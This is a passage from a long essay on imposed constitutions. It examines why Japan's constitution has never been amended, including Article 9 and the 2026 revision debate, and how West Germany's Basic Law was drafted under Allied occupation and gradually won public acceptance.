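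Eighteen years later, there has still been no reform. Shinzo Abe, who returned as prime minister in December 2012, first tried to make amendments easier by lowering the threshold in each house from two-thirds to a simple majority, but gave up after intense criticism. By 2017 he had two-thirds support in both houses, but the Diet still proposed no amendment. The bargain between left and right explains the Cold War decades fairly well, but something else must have kept the text unchanged since then, and the strict amendment rule can't be the whole explanation.

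### Changing the practice instead of the text

The rest of the explanation may be that the right had already got much of what it wanted. Suppose that, in the example, a looser reading of Article 9 gives the right 2 of the 3 points it hoped to gain by removing the clause. It now has 9 points under the existing constitution. Starting a fight over the text would give it an expected 8 points, even with a 90 percent chance of winning, so it would rather leave the text alone.

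Article 9 of Japan's constitution bans armed forces and any "other war potential". Within a few years of the constitution's adoption, after the Korean War broke out in 1950, the government created a police reserve, which became a security force and then, in 1954, the Self-Defense Forces. These have the usual equipment of an army, navy and air force.

Yokodaido sets out the government's justification, which starts from the preamble's recognition of a right to live in peace and Article 13's protection of life and liberty. The government argued that Article 9 therefore cannot forbid Japan to defend itself, and that forces limited to the minimum necessary for self-defense are not "war potential". Most constitutional scholars disagreed. When a law magazine surveyed them in 1969, 70 percent said the Self-Defense Forces were unconstitutional, and about 80 percent said so in 1981.

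The public and the opposition parties nevertheless got used to the Self-Defense Forces. In 1991 Japan still felt unable to join the coalition against Iraq and contributed about $13 billion instead. A 1992 law let it send troops on United Nations peacekeeping missions. In 1994 a Socialist, Tomiichi Murayama, became prime minister in a coalition with the LDP and dropped his party's long-standing position that the forces were unconstitutional.

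In 2014 Abe's cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 again. Japan could now use force when someone attacked a close partner, if the attack threatened Japan's survival and there was no other way to respond. Protesters gathered outside the Diet day after day, but Abe's coalition won the next three national elections. In one poll, about half of respondents thought the reinterpretation was unconstitutional, yet most did not want to repeal the laws based on it.

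The constitution is also short and leaves many matters to ordinary law, which made this kind of change easy. Its English translation has 4,986 words, against a median of 13,630 for the 190 constitutions in one comparison, and only four of those are shorter. In 1994 the Diet replaced the system for electing the lower house by passing a statute, a change that would require a constitutional amendment in some countries.

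A vague text can still restrain a government if courts interpret it strictly. Japan's Supreme Court can strike down laws, but by 2019 it had used that power against only ten statutes in more than seventy years. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, an office inside the government, does much of the interpreting. It checks bills before they reach the Diet and advises ministers on what the constitution allows.

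Legal scholars then argued that an amendment is a waste of time and effort if an ordinary law or an accepted interpretation can achieve the same thing. Because the constitution is so flexible, almost every proposed amendment is unnecessary by this standard. For instance, a clause recognizing the Self-Defense Forces would be pointless because the government already treats them as constitutional.

Yokodaido thinks the gap between the constitution's text and what governments do is unhealthy, because people have become so used to it that they no longer expect the text to bind anyone. In his view, the constitution is stable because it no longer matters very much, and admirers abroad mistake its stability for approval.

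This is a serious challenge to anyone who treats eighty years without an amendment as consent. But most of his evidence concerns Article 9 and the organization of government. It doesn't show that the Japanese are indifferent to their rights or to having a parliament that chooses the prime minister.

Even Article 9 still has some force. In March 2026 Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since the previous autumn and a strong supporter of revision, visited Donald Trump at the White House. According to the ANU Japan Institute's *Defining a 'normal' country*, she reportedly told him that the constitution did not allow Japan to send forces to help secure the Strait of Hormuz. She may have been glad of the excuse, but it only works if others believe the rule is binding. A prime minister who benefits from the clause also has one less reason to remove it.

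Voters seem to have wanted to keep the limit. Unseen Japan's *64% Say No to Constitutional Revision for SDF Hormuz Deployment* (2026) reports a Kyodo News poll from that April that found 64.4 percent opposed to amending the constitution to allow the Hormuz deployment. The Japanese may accept the constitution as they have lived under it, including the Self-Defense Forces and the limits on using them, more than its exact 1946 wording.

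### The revision effort of 2026

Revisionists now have their best opportunity in years. On February 8, 2026, the LDP won two-thirds of the lower house on its own, and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, added to that majority. In April, Takaichi told her party that she wanted an amendment proposal "in sight" by its next annual convention, which the LDP has since moved forward to February 2027.

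The obstacle to amendment is the upper house. The LDP did badly in the July 2025 election there, leaving its coalition without a simple majority, let alone the two-thirds an amendment requires, so it needs opposition votes. According to Japan Today's *Path to Amendment Uncertain 80 Years After Promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026), the parties have made the most progress on an emergency clause, which could extend lawmakers' terms after a disaster or an attack, or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. They have exchanged views on an outline, but the LDP has not yet set up the drafting committee that its coalition partner wants.

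The two ruling parties disagree on Article 9. The LDP would keep the present wording, including the ban on war potential, and add a new article that mentions the Self-Defense Forces. This would mostly write existing practice into the constitution, though lawyers would have to work out how the ban and the forces fit together. The Japan Innovation Party would delete the paragraph containing the ban and provide for a national defense force instead.

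The Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), reports that on November 5 the LDP asked a lower-house commission to hold a focused debate on Article 9. Kimie Hatano, a Communist member, answered that the public was not asking for an amendment and that the commission should not be meeting at all. When the debate took place two weeks later, she argued that the real problem was the LDP's record of breaking Article 9.

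Hatano's claim about the public is only partly right. Jiji Press' *Half in Japan Supports Constitutional Revision* (2026) reports a May poll in which 50.3 percent said revision was necessary, 25.6 percent said it was not, and 24.1 percent were unsure. But only 48 percent of supporters, or about 24 percent of everyone polled, chose recognition of the Self-Defense Forces as the first change to make. Another 23.9 percent of supporters chose an emergency clause.

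Jiji's annual survey on the constitution, also from May, found 53.2 percent in favor of amendment. *Majority in Japan Backs Constitutional Amendments* (2026) reports that support reached about 60 percent among people in their forties to sixties but stayed below half among those under 40 and those over 70. The lower support among people under 40 doesn't fit the common idea that only an older generation with memories of the war is blocking amendment.

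The Standard's *More than 80pc in Japan back enshrining Self Defense Forces in constitution* reports a much higher figure, from a February Kyodo survey that it presents as a poll of the public. Kyodo approached 465 people, and 81.1 percent of the 403 who replied supported adding the forces to Article 9. The lower house has exactly 465 members, so the people surveyed were almost certainly the politicians who had just won seats. If so, support for the change is much higher in the new chamber than among the voters who elected it.

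Constitutional reform was a low priority for those voters. Jiji's *Road to Constitutional Revisions Emerging as Key Topic* (2026) noted just before the election that the campaign had included little debate about the constitution. The Asahi Shimbun's *Voters have less interest in LDP, Nippon Ishin policy goals* reports that constitutional reform ranks well below the cost of living and other everyday economic concerns.

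In *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, Sakaiya (2026) warns against treating support for Takaichi as support for revision. Using a survey that the University of Tokyo and the *Asahi Shimbun* ran in March and April, he finds that voters broadly back the expansion of Japan's defenses but do not share the LDP's view that Article 9 has to change.

That combination makes sense if people think the existing arrangement works. It also helps explain why two-thirds majorities have achieved so little. Many people favor revision in general, but far fewer agree on any particular revision, and few care enough to reward a government for spending months on it. An Article 9 proposal by February looks unlikely. An emergency clause has a better chance, though it too would need opposition support.

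### What a Japanese amendment would mean

Conservatives of the 1950s such as Hatoyama and Kishi wanted to revise the constitution partly because foreigners had imposed it. Some politicians still think this way, including those in Sanseito, a nationalist party that wants the Japanese people to write a new constitution for themselves. The American legal theorist Jed Rubenfeld, whom Yokodaido cites, argues more generally that a constitution takes root only if people see it as one they gave themselves. He uses Japan as an example of the doubts that remain when they don't.

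Takaichi has recently used milder language. In a September message to a group of conservative lawmakers, which Mizushima quotes in a November 2026 essay, she said that the constitution should have "regular updating" to meet the needs of the times. Mizushima distrusts her haste, but calling for updates implies accepting the constitution as Japan's own and intending to keep it.

Whether an amendment would reject the imposed text or complete its adoption depends on the amendment. Replacing the whole constitution, as Sanseito wants, would reject it. The LDP's addition to Article 9 would keep the occupation's wording and add an arrangement that Japanese governments worked out over seventy years. Sakaiya presents amending Article 9 as a way to defend constitutionalism, the principle that a constitution should actually limit those in power. The Japan Innovation Party's draft is harder to classify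 because it would remove one of the best-known parts of the American draft, but would do so through the constitution's own amendment procedure and keep nearly everything else.

Any of these changes, if made under Article 96, would also give voters a direct vote on part of the constitution, which nobody offered them in 1946. A defeat for the government would matter as much as a victory, because voters who refused to change Article 9 would have chosen to keep a clause they had until then only inherited.

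Such a vote would still be limited, because it would cover one provision rather than the whole text and the Diet would decide what to put on the ballot, much as MacArthur decided which draft the Japanese could consider. But this time voters would know who wrote both versions, newspapers could report it, and voters would be free to keep the old text.

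## How West Germany's Basic Law was written, 1948 to 1949

Unlike MacArthur's staff in Japan, the Allies in western Germany left the drafting to German politicians, though they set a few general requirements and could reject the result. The two sides then argued for months, mostly about taxes, and the Germans got more of what they wanted than one might expect of an occupied country.

The United States, Britain and France each governed a zone of western Germany, and the Soviet Union governed the east. The western zones were divided into states with elected parliaments. In the American zone, elected conventions had written state constitutions in 1946 on the orders of General Lucius Clay, later the American military governor. Voters approved these constitutions, but Clay suspended some provisions, including one for socializing industry in Hesse.

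From February to June 1948 the three Western powers met in London to plan a West German state. Hahn, Richter and colleagues show in *Cornerstone of Democracy* (1995) that the three disagreed about what form it should take. France wanted a loose league of states with no directly elected national parliament, because its diplomats feared that another Reichstag would revive German nationalism. The Americans and British wanted a central government strong enough to rebuild the economy and help hold back the Soviet Union. In March the Soviets walked out of the joint Allied council, and France, which risked isolation, accepted the creation of a West German state. But the three powers could not agree on a list of constitutional principles, so they gave the Germans very few. The Germans were free to write the text at least as much because of this disagreement as because of any Allied belief in self-determination.

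### The Frankfurt Documents

On July 1, 1948, Clay, Sir Brian Robertson of Britain and Pierre Koenig of France met the eleven state premiers in Frankfurt and took turns reading three documents to them. The chilly atmosphere reminded Hans Simons, an American official, of Versailles, where his father had been in the German delegation that received the peace treaty in 1919.

*Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (1948), available in full from German History in Documents and Images, required the premiers to convene a constituent assembly by September 1, with roughly one delegate for every 750,000 people. The constitution had to be democratic and federal, protect the rights of the states, provide "adequate authority" and guarantee individual rights. If the governors found that it met these principles, each state would hold a referendum, and approval in two-thirds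 of the states would make it binding on all of them. The governors also asked the premiers to review the state boundaries, and outlined the powers the Allies would keep.

The Allies set out more detailed requirements in a confidential Letter of Advice to the governors on how to judge the finished text. Under it, the central government could raise only the money it needed for its own tasks, and the states would control the rest. The Allies kept the letter from the Germans to avoid seeming to dictate, so the Germans began work without knowing the standard they would have to meet. In November, Clay conceded that this gave them an excuse for missing it.

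### Why it is called a basic law

A week after the Frankfurt meeting, the premiers met in Koblenz and agreed on a reply. They were willing to organize the western zones, but they feared that a West German constitution would make the division of the country permanent. They also argued that a people could not exercise self-determination under occupation. In *The "Koblenz Decisions" of the West German Minister Presidents* (1948), they proposed to put off a real constitution until a solution for all of Germany was possible and Germany had recovered enough of its sovereignty. Until then, a "Parliamentary Council" chosen by the state parliaments would draft a "basic law", which would not be put to a referendum.

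American officials told German party leaders not to expect better terms, while the British hinted that small changes were possible. On July 26 the premiers accepted the Allied plan. In return, Robertson and Koenig persuaded Clay to let the premiers call the text a "basic law (provisional constitution)" and to refer the referendum question to the three governments, which eventually dropped the referendum.

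The premiers avoided a referendum because it would make the Basic Law look too permanent, while the British worried that the result might make it look too weak. In March 1949 Robertson called a popular vote a "disastrous course" because Communists, the far right and Catholic bishops might together hold the yes vote to about 60 percent of those entitled to vote, which Soviet propaganda would exploit. By avoiding a referendum, the premiers and the British gave up the most direct test of whether West Germans accepted the Basic Law.

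### The experts and the Parliamentary Council

In August about 30 experts met on an island in the Chiemsee, a Bavarian lake, to prepare a draft. Hans Ehard, the Bavarian premier, had invited them, and he admitted that he wanted Bavaria to influence the constitution as much as possible, according to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Constitutional Convention at Herrenchiemsee*. The first article of their draft declared that the state exists for the sake of people, not people for the sake of the state.

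The Parliamentary Council, with 65 voting members, opened in Bonn on September 1 and started from this draft. The Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian partner, the CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) held 27 seats each, the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) held five, and three small parties shared the rest. Konrad Adenauer of the CDU was president, and Carlo Schmid of the SPD chaired the main committee. With the FDP's help, either large party could have outvoted the other, but both knew that a constitution one of them opposed would not last long.

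The drafters took much of the Basic Law from German history. Kadelbach's *The Frankfurt Documents* traces the parliamentary system and some of the rights to the Weimar constitution of 1919, which had failed to stop Hitler. The drafters also tried to fix that constitution's faults by weakening the president and allowing parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. Other provisions, such as those on human dignity and asylum, were a reaction to Nazi rule. Four women sat on the Council, and *75 Years German Basic Law* credits them with securing the article on equal rights for women and men. An American had written the corresponding provision in Japan's constitution.

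The Allies took little part in any of this. They did want a constitutional court, but the Germans were already planning one.

Germans wrote the Basic Law, but the German public was not much involved. Reimer (2024), in *„…in einen Nebel der Anonymität gehüllt…“*, quotes a participant who complained in 1949 that a "fog of anonymity" had surrounded the Council from its first day and that most Germans never knew enough about its work.

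### The dispute over money

The Council wanted a single federal agency to collect taxes because this was cheaper, and it wanted the central government to help poor states. Schleswig-Holstein, for example, had taken in so many refugees that its population had doubled, and it could not pay for adequate schools. The French objected because they thought a German government with less money would be less dangerous. Clay also objected because he suspected that the SPD wanted a strong central government so that it could nationalize industry.

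In October the Allied liaison officers, who followed the Council's work for the governors, asked to see Adenauer. He declined, citing a slight car accident, but soon afterwards travelled to Switzerland. The officers explained their objections to his deputy instead. When he answered that Germany could not afford two sets of tax offices, one officer replied that a dictatorship would no doubt be the most efficient system.

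On November 22 the governors gave the Council a memorandum containing the main points of the secret letter, without revealing their source. The main committee treated the memorandum as commentary and resolved to carry on as representatives of the German people. Schmid wanted to finish the text and make the governors choose between accepting it and openly dictating changes. He seems to have guessed, correctly, that they needed a West German government too badly to reject the text.

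By February 1949 the large parties had reached a compromise. The SPD accepted the Bundesrat, a second chamber in which the state governments would sit, and in return got a federal tax administration and payments to poorer states. On March 2 the governors presented "suggestions" that would have narrowed the federal government's power to make laws, split up the tax administration and forbidden the payments. Nearly all the new concessions would therefore have come from the SPD.

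The SPD exaggerated when it claimed that the Allied version would make it impossible to socialize industry. A British minister told Parliament that the federal government could still legislate on the ownership of industry where a single state clearly could not, or where one state's law would harm others (Hansard, 1949).

A French diplomat delivered something close to an ultimatum on March 25 and then ended the meeting without discussion. But the Allies were less united than he implied. Two weeks earlier, the British cabinet had decided against forcing changes on the Germans. *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution* (Birke 1995) shows that Robertson planned to veto any draft that the CDU and FDP might pass without the SPD, even though it would have met the Allied requirements. He thought such a draft would be politically useless because the SPD could block it in the states.

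The British sympathized with the SPD's position even though they did not greatly trust Germans. Robertson's liaison officer thought the February compromise acceptable, but he also described the average German politician as "the nationalistic animal of yesterday".

With the Allies divided, each German party could be tempted to use them against the other, as Cuban factions had used the Americans after 1902. The British suspected Adenauer of hoping that the governors would win back concessions his party had made to the SPD. In December the SPD had accused him of trying this at a meeting with the governors, and the row nearly stopped the Council's work. But American officials heard that Adenauer also feared, with good reason, that he would look like a collaborator if he sided with the Allies and they then gave in.

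### How the Allies gave way

The three foreign ministers met in early April 1949 in Washington, where they also signed the North Atlantic Treaty. Ernest Bevin of Britain argued that the German welfare system could not work without payments to poorer states. Robert Schuman of France worried that the payments would weaken the states, but he gave in after Dean Acheson of the United States told him that federal grants had strengthened the American states. State Department officials had already warned that if the Allies insisted on more changes, Germans would blame them for whatever later went wrong with the constitution.

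On April 8 the ministers approved a message offering the Germans a compromise, but they left its timing to the governors, and Clay held it back for two weeks. Robertson thought the delay was a mistake. On April 14 he gave Schmid and another SPD negotiator, Walter Menzel, what he called "pretty clear hints" about the message's contents, hoping to strengthen the party's moderates. On April 20 the SPD, led by Kurt Schumacher, met in Hanover and firmly rejected the Allied demands. The message reached the Council two days later, so it looked as if Schumacher had forced three occupying powers to compromise.

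The ministers had given way twelve days before the Hanover meeting, and the SPD's negotiators largely knew this. Birke concludes that the party was not risking much. Its earlier refusals mattered more, because in March nobody had promised it anything, and the British wanted to compromise mainly because they feared losing its support.

The governors and the Germans settled the remaining differences in Frankfurt on April 25. At one point Clay left his chair and walked over to the German delegation to explain a proposal himself. The main disputes ended as follows:

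| Dispute | What the Germans wanted | What the Allies wanted | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second chamber | Bavaria wanted a powerful chamber to represent the states. The SPD accepted the Bundesrat only as part of a compromise. | A chamber strong enough to protect the states | Bavaria and the Allies got the Bundesrat, but Bavarians complained that it was too weak. |
| Federal lawmaking | The SPD wanted broad powers to keep law and the economy uniform. | France and the United States wanted narrower powers. | Mostly the SPD. The Allies added a formula about economic opportunity that changed little. |
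| Tax collection | The SPD and FDP wanted one federal agency. | France and the United States wanted the states to run their own taxes. | Mostly the Allies. The final text separated federal and state revenues, with tax offices to match. |
| Payments to poorer states | A majority of the Council wanted them. | France and the United States opposed them until April. Britain came to support them. | The Council, but the Bundesrat had to approve the payments. |
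| Catholic schools | The bishops and some Christian Democrats wanted stronger guarantees. | Britain asked the Vatican to calm the bishops, then stayed out of it. | The SPD and FDP, who refused to reopen the compromise. |

Robertson's liaison officer later argued that Clay's rigidity had produced a less federal constitution than the Allies could have had without a confrontation. This is a little unfair to Clay, who did get separate tax administrations. But the clause on legal and economic unity, which the governors had meant to limit federal lawmaking, later became a justification for expanding it.

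### "Free from foreign influences"

In late April the leaders of the main parties declared that they had been "guided in their decisions by German considerations and free from foreign influences". This was not quite true, as the dispute over taxes had made clear.

The party leaders had the Treaty of Versailles in mind. The victors of the First World War had dictated it, and nationalists spent the next fourteen years accusing the democratic politicians who accepted it of betraying Germany. The party leaders tried to protect the new constitution from the same attack by declaring that all of them had acted freely. In effect, each also promised not to call the others collaborators.

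The promise lasted only until June, when the SPD boasted in its election platform that the "Allies and their German assistants" would never have created a workable state. Adenauer responded by revealing Robertson's hints and calling the stand at Hanover a fraud. Schumacher denied the charge and called him "Lügenauer", a pun on the German word for lying, but Adenauer was right. Both large parties in West Germany campaigned on the occupiers' role, a subject that censors had kept out of the newspapers in Japan.

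Kadelbach describes three views that German jurists held in the early years: that the Allies had dictated the Basic Law, that it was a compromise between the Allies and the Germans, and that it was an independent German achievement. The compromise view fits the records best, if one separates the text from the decision to have one. Germans wrote nearly all of the text and won most of the arguments about it, but the Allies decided that there would be a West German state, and when. Schmid (1978) wrote in *Heute vor 30 Jahren trat der Parlamentarische Rat zusammen* that the Federal Republic owed its existence to the occupying powers' decisions, not to an autonomous German will.

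### Approval, and Bavaria's no

The Council passed the Basic Law by 53 votes to 12 on May 8, 1949, four years to the day after Germany's surrender. The governors approved it on May 12 in the *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (1949), which praised the text but suspended parts of it. The Council had included Berlin in the new state, but the governors allowed the city only a few nonvoting representatives. They also barred the federal government from using its emergency power to command state police until the occupation authorities approved. They froze state boundaries everywhere except the southwest, though they had asked the premiers to review those boundaries less than a year before.

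Ten of the eleven state parliaments approved the Basic Law between May 18 and 21. Bavaria's parliament voted no because it wanted more power for the states, but it accepted that the Basic Law would apply there anyway. The rule that two-thirds of the states could bind the rest came from the Frankfurt Documents. The Council promulgated the text on May 23.

Bavaria's objection resembled the one Clay and Koenig had pressed all winter. When the Allies gave way to the Council's majority, the Basic Law became more of a German product but less acceptable to the Bavarians. Their parliament had a better claim than most to say that the constitution had been imposed on it, though mainly by other Germans.

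### The Occupation Statute

The Basic Law was at first subordinate to the Allies' Occupation Statute, which appears in the *Decisions of the Conference of the Foreign Ministers* (1949). Under the statute, the Allies kept control of many areas, including disarmament, foreign affairs, reparations, foreign trade and the heavy industry of the Ruhr. Ordinary federal laws took effect after 21 days unless the Allies objected. The Allies could also take back full authority if they thought this essential to security, to democratic government in Germany or to their international obligations.

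After the Council ignored the November memorandum, the French tried to use the statute to dictate how the federal government and the states would divide taxes, but the Americans blocked this.

Any amendment to the Basic Law also needed the Allies' express approval. The Allies had agreed that this decision must be unanimous, so France alone could have stopped West Germans from changing their constitution. Contiades and Fotiadou judge imposition by whether a people can alter its constitution. By that test, the Basic Law was more heavily imposed in its first years than its drafting suggests.

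The foreign ministers emphasized self-government in public, but in a secret paper dated the same day, the *Agreed Memorandum Regarding the Principles Governing the Exercise of Powers* (1949), they recorded that they still held supreme authority and could alter any German law or administrative decision.

The statute took effect on September 21, 1949, and the Allies revised it in March 1951. It ended on May 5, 1955, under the agreements that brought West Germany into NATO, though the Allies kept some rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole until reunification.

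### Article 146

Article 146, the last article of the Basic Law, reflected the premiers' objection of July 1948. It stated that the Basic Law would cease to be in force on the day a constitution adopted by a free decision of the German people took effect.

At Koblenz, the premiers had postponed a real constitution until Germany was united and sovereign. Schmid took up the same problem in a 1948 speech to the Council, asking what the names "Parliamentary Council" and "Basic Law" meant. He began his answer with how the people of a sovereign state make a constitution. West Germans did not yet have a sovereign state, and Germans in the Soviet zone could not take part at all.

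Article 146 fits awkwardly with the 1949 preamble, which declared that the German people had adopted the Basic Law by virtue of their constituent power. The preamble also described the new order as transitional and claimed to act for the Germans who could not take part. If the Basic Law was already a free act of constituent power, it is hard to see why Article 146 had to promise one later. If Preuss is right that nobody can exercise constituent power on command, Article 146 seems more accurate than the preamble.

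A provision like Article 146 of the Basic Law gives people living under an imposed constitution an explicit right to replace it, and lets politicians cooperate with an occupier without claiming that the result is final. But Article 146 set no deadline and did not specify who should call an assembly or whether a referendum was required. Germans could leave it unused indefinitely, and in 1990 they reunited without using it.

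## How Germans came to accept the Basic Law

In March 1949, two months before the Basic Law took effect, the Allensbach polling institute asked West Germans how interested they were in the future constitution. Forty percent said they were indifferent, 33 percent moderately interested and 21 percent very interested. By 2024, 81 percent of Germans thought the Basic Law had proved itself, according to *75 Jahre Grundgesetz* (Vorländer, Herold et al. 2024). Historians can follow this change fairly closely because American officials began polling Germans in 1945 and German institutes continued after them.

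### From indifference to pride

The first American surveys were discouraging. Dalton's *Changing Political Cultures* reports that about a sixth of the population were unrepentant Nazis, and that for several years half the public thought National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. More than two-thirds of people in the American zone preferred to leave politics to others. Opinion was not clearly improving while the Parliamentary Council drafted the Basic Law. In November 1946, two-thirds of those polled in the American zone rejected Nazism and communism equally, but by February 1949 only about half did, according to German History in Documents and Images.

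After 1949 the American High Commission ran more than 100 further surveys, which Merritt (1980) summarizes in *Political perspectives in Germany*. By 1955 most West Germans accepted their new institutions and supported Adenauer's government, even when they disliked its policies. The Allies' continued control over parts of the government bothered them most. They seem to have resented this control more than the constitution the Allies had ordered.

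In the early 1950s, most Germans still said that their country's best years had been under the emperors or under Hitler before the war. In 1951, 35 percent named Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany in 1871, as the man who had done the most for the country. By 1964, only 18 percent did. Over the same period, the share who thought that members of parliament represented the public interest doubled, and support for democracy as the best form of government rose from a bare majority to near unanimity.

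In 1959 the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked people in five countries what made them proud of their country. Only 7 percent of West Germans mentioned political institutions, compared with 46 percent of Britons and 85 percent of Americans. A third of West Germans mentioned the economy. According to *Politische Kultur in Ost und West*, a set of lecture slides on German politics, these findings led to the pessimistic conclusion that West Germany was a "fair-weather democracy" that would collapse in its first crisis. The country survived a recession in 1966 and 1967, the rise of a new far-right party and the left-wing terrorism of the 1970s.

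By 1978 the share of West Germans naming political institutions as a source of pride had reached 31 percent, according to the political scientist David Conradt. A decade later, *Der Deutschen Stolz* (1989) reported that West Germans named the Basic Law first, ahead of the economy and the welfare state, and were as proud of it as the British were of their monarchy. The wording of the question probably accounts for some of this increase. Almond and Verba had let people answer in their own words, while the later survey offered seven choices. It is easier to pick a constitution from a list than to think of it unprompted.

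### Why opinion changed

The economy is the most obvious explanation. West Germany was in ruins in 1949 but had full employment by 1955, whereas Germans associated the Weimar Republic with inflation and mass unemployment. Dalton thinks prosperity won support for the new system in its first years, and that by the 1970s this support had become a more general commitment to democracy. Conradt's figure fits this account, since pride in political institutions more than quadrupled between 1959 and 1978 even though growth had slowed sharply by then. Prosperity can explain why West Germans first supported the Basic Law, but not why they remained attached to it when the economy worsened.

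The new state also gave the people most likely to oppose it reasons to support it. By 1950 about eight million expellees, Germans who had fled or been driven from eastern Europe, lived in West Germany. A 1952 law compensated people who had lost their property by taxing those who had kept theirs. The expellees had their own party, which joined Adenauer's government in 1953 but lost all its seats four years later, as many of its voters moved to the larger parties. This is good evidence that the expellees were settling into ordinary politics.

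Former Nazis got a similar offer through a 1951 law that let most of the civil servants whom the Allies had dismissed return to public service. Merritt's surveys suggest that this suited the public, which had turned against the Nazi leaders and organizations but wanted to move on from the whole era. The policy was unjust to the Nazis' victims, who could find themselves before judges who had served Hitler, but it probably made the Basic Law safer because the returning officials now had careers to lose. Dalton adds that Nazi purges and the defeat had broken the aristocratic and business elites who had opposed the Weimar Republic, so few powerful people wanted to bring back an older order.

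The Western alliance mattered partly because joining it was the way to end the occupation. According to Merritt, some West Germans would have preferred neutrality but thought the United States would not allow it and that refusing to join the West would delay their independence. Weimar's democrats were burdened by the Treaty of Versailles, while politicians under the Basic Law could point to a steady recovery of sovereignty up to 1955, when West Germany joined NATO. The timing is consistent with an effect on support for the constitution, but any such effect is an inference because the surveys covered foreign policy.

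Generational change is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Young people were more democratic than their elders, and Dalton suggests that educating new citizens may have mattered more than re-educating old ones. But suppose that half of all adults preferred democracy in the early 1950s, and that younger people had replaced a quarter of the adult population by the mid-1960s. Even if every one of the newcomers preferred democracy, total support would have been:

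0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 62.5%

Actual support was close to 100 percent, so most of the older skeptics must have changed their minds, or at least stopped telling pollsters what they thought.

### The Constitutional Court

The Federal Constitutional Court began work in 1951. Article 21 of the Basic Law allows it to ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order. In 1952 it banned the Socialist Reich Party, which was led by former Nazis and had won 11 percent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony the year before. In 1956 it banned the Communist Party, which had won only about 2 percent in the previous national election.

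The party bans make election results a less reliable measure of acceptance, since voters who rejected the Basic Law had fewer parties to vote for. But the bans can't explain the opinion polls, because people could still tell an interviewer that they missed the emperor.

The Lüth judgment of 1958 brought the Basic Law further into everyday life. Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The film's producer and distributor sued, and a Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop because the civil code forbade deliberately harming someone in an immoral way. The Constitutional Court overturned the order. It held that basic rights protect citizens against the state and also express values that judges must respect when they apply any law, including the law that governs disputes between private parties.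 After that, a dispute with a landlord or an employer could raise a constitutional question, and citizens who lost in the ordinary courts could complain to the Constitutional Court themselves.

Politicians also used the Court. When Adenauer's government decided in 1952 to join a European army, the Social Democrats argued that the Basic Law gave it no power to raise troops. *The Basic Law* (Kommers 2000) describes how the opposition, the government and the federal president took turns asking the Court for a ruling. Parliament settled the matter by amendment before the Court had to decide. But only three years after the Allies approved the Basic Law, all sides had accepted that it was supreme and that the Court could interpret it.

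No one has directly measured how much the Court changed public opinion. The best indirect evidence is which institutions Germans like. In the survey from the late 1980s, they were proudest of the Basic Law and least proud of parliament, which the Basic Law had created. In 2024, 76 percent trusted the Court and only 36 percent trusted parliament. If Germans liked the Basic Law mainly because they were satisfied with how the country was governed, they would probably think better of parliament. They seem to value the constitution more for its rights and for the Court that enforces them.

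### Constitutional patriotism

In the 1970s, the political scientist Dolf Sternberger named this attachment "constitutional patriotism". Schaal, Vorländer and Ritzi explain in *60 Jahre Grundgesetz* that he meant loyalty to a living constitution that citizens have made their own, rather than a purely emotional bond with the nation and its history. Sternberger thought that patriotism was older than nationalism and had once meant the love of free laws. He had the Federal Republic in mind and wanted its citizens to defend it.

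The philosopher Jürgen Habermas took up the term "constitutional patriotism" in 1986, during a public dispute among historians over whether Germans could come to treat the Nazi years as a more ordinary part of their past. He meant loyalty to universal principles such as equal rights and democracy, which people interpret in light of their own history, and for Germans that history includes Auschwitz. Someone who blocks the road to a missile base may count as a constitutional patriot in Habermas's sense if she thinks the government is betraying the principles it claims to serve, but she is less likely to count as one in Sternberger's.

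Both versions help explain how people can embrace a constitution that foreigners helped shape, because loyalty to what the text protects, or to what citizens have made of it, does not depend on who wrote it.

A common objection to constitutional patriotism is that universal principles give a German no reason to be loyal to Germany's constitution instead of Denmark's. Habermas answers that people meet these principles through their own country's history and institutions, but this brings back some of the national feeling that the idea was supposed to replace. Others find constitutional patriotism a "bloodless, elitist concept", in the words of a Worldcrunch article.

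Polls suggest that few Germans are purely constitutional patriots, proud of the Basic Law but not of their country. In the 2009 survey by Schaal and colleagues, 74 percent were proud of the Basic Law and 78 percent were proud to be German, so most were proud of both. Of those who felt no pride in their country, 54 percent were proud of its constitution, but they made up at most one German in eight. Many Germans also don't think about the Basic Law much. Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach's *70 Jahre Grundgesetz* (2019) reports that half had no idea how long it had been in force. In 2024, only 44 percent said it played an important role in their everyday lives, according to SINUS-Institut's *Germans rate their Basic Law positively, but are not particularly enthusiastic*.

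### East Germany's constitution

East Germany adopted a constitution in the same year as West Germany. Hahn and colleagues report that Hans Simons, the American official who followed the work in Bonn, thought both were "made primarily for international purposes". German Communists shaped the eastern text under Soviet supervision, but it borrowed heavily from the Weimar constitution and promised free speech and even a right to strike.

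By official count, East Germans discussed the draft of their 1949 constitution at more than 9,000 meetings and proposed 503 changes. The West had no comparable public discussion, and most people there barely knew what the Parliamentary Council was doing. In 1968 East Germany's ruling party replaced the 1949 constitution with one whose first article established the party's leading role, and officials reported that about 94 percent of voters approved it in a referendum. That vote was not free, but West Germans have never had a referendum on the Basic Law.

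The East German regime nevertheless depended on force. Soviet tanks put down a workers' uprising in June 1953, and about three million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. By the late 1980s, fewer than half of young East Germans identified with the regime's principles, according to Dalton. In 1989 the Soviet Union did not send troops to save the government, which fell within weeks. The state and its constitution ceased to exist on October 3, 1990.

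The contrast with East Germany is hard to reconcile with the idea that Germans, used to obeying authority, would have accepted whatever their occupiers gave them. It doesn't show which difference mattered most, because East Germany lacked prosperity, free elections and an independent court all at once. But it suggests that good wording and organized public discussion do little to win acceptance when citizens cannot use the rights in the text or vote the government out.

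East Germans had meanwhile come to support democracy without living under it. In 1990, 79 percent of them called it the best form of government, compared with 81 percent of West Germans. Dalton suggests that the regime helped build this support by praising democracy for forty years while withholding it.

### Accession or a new constitution in 1990

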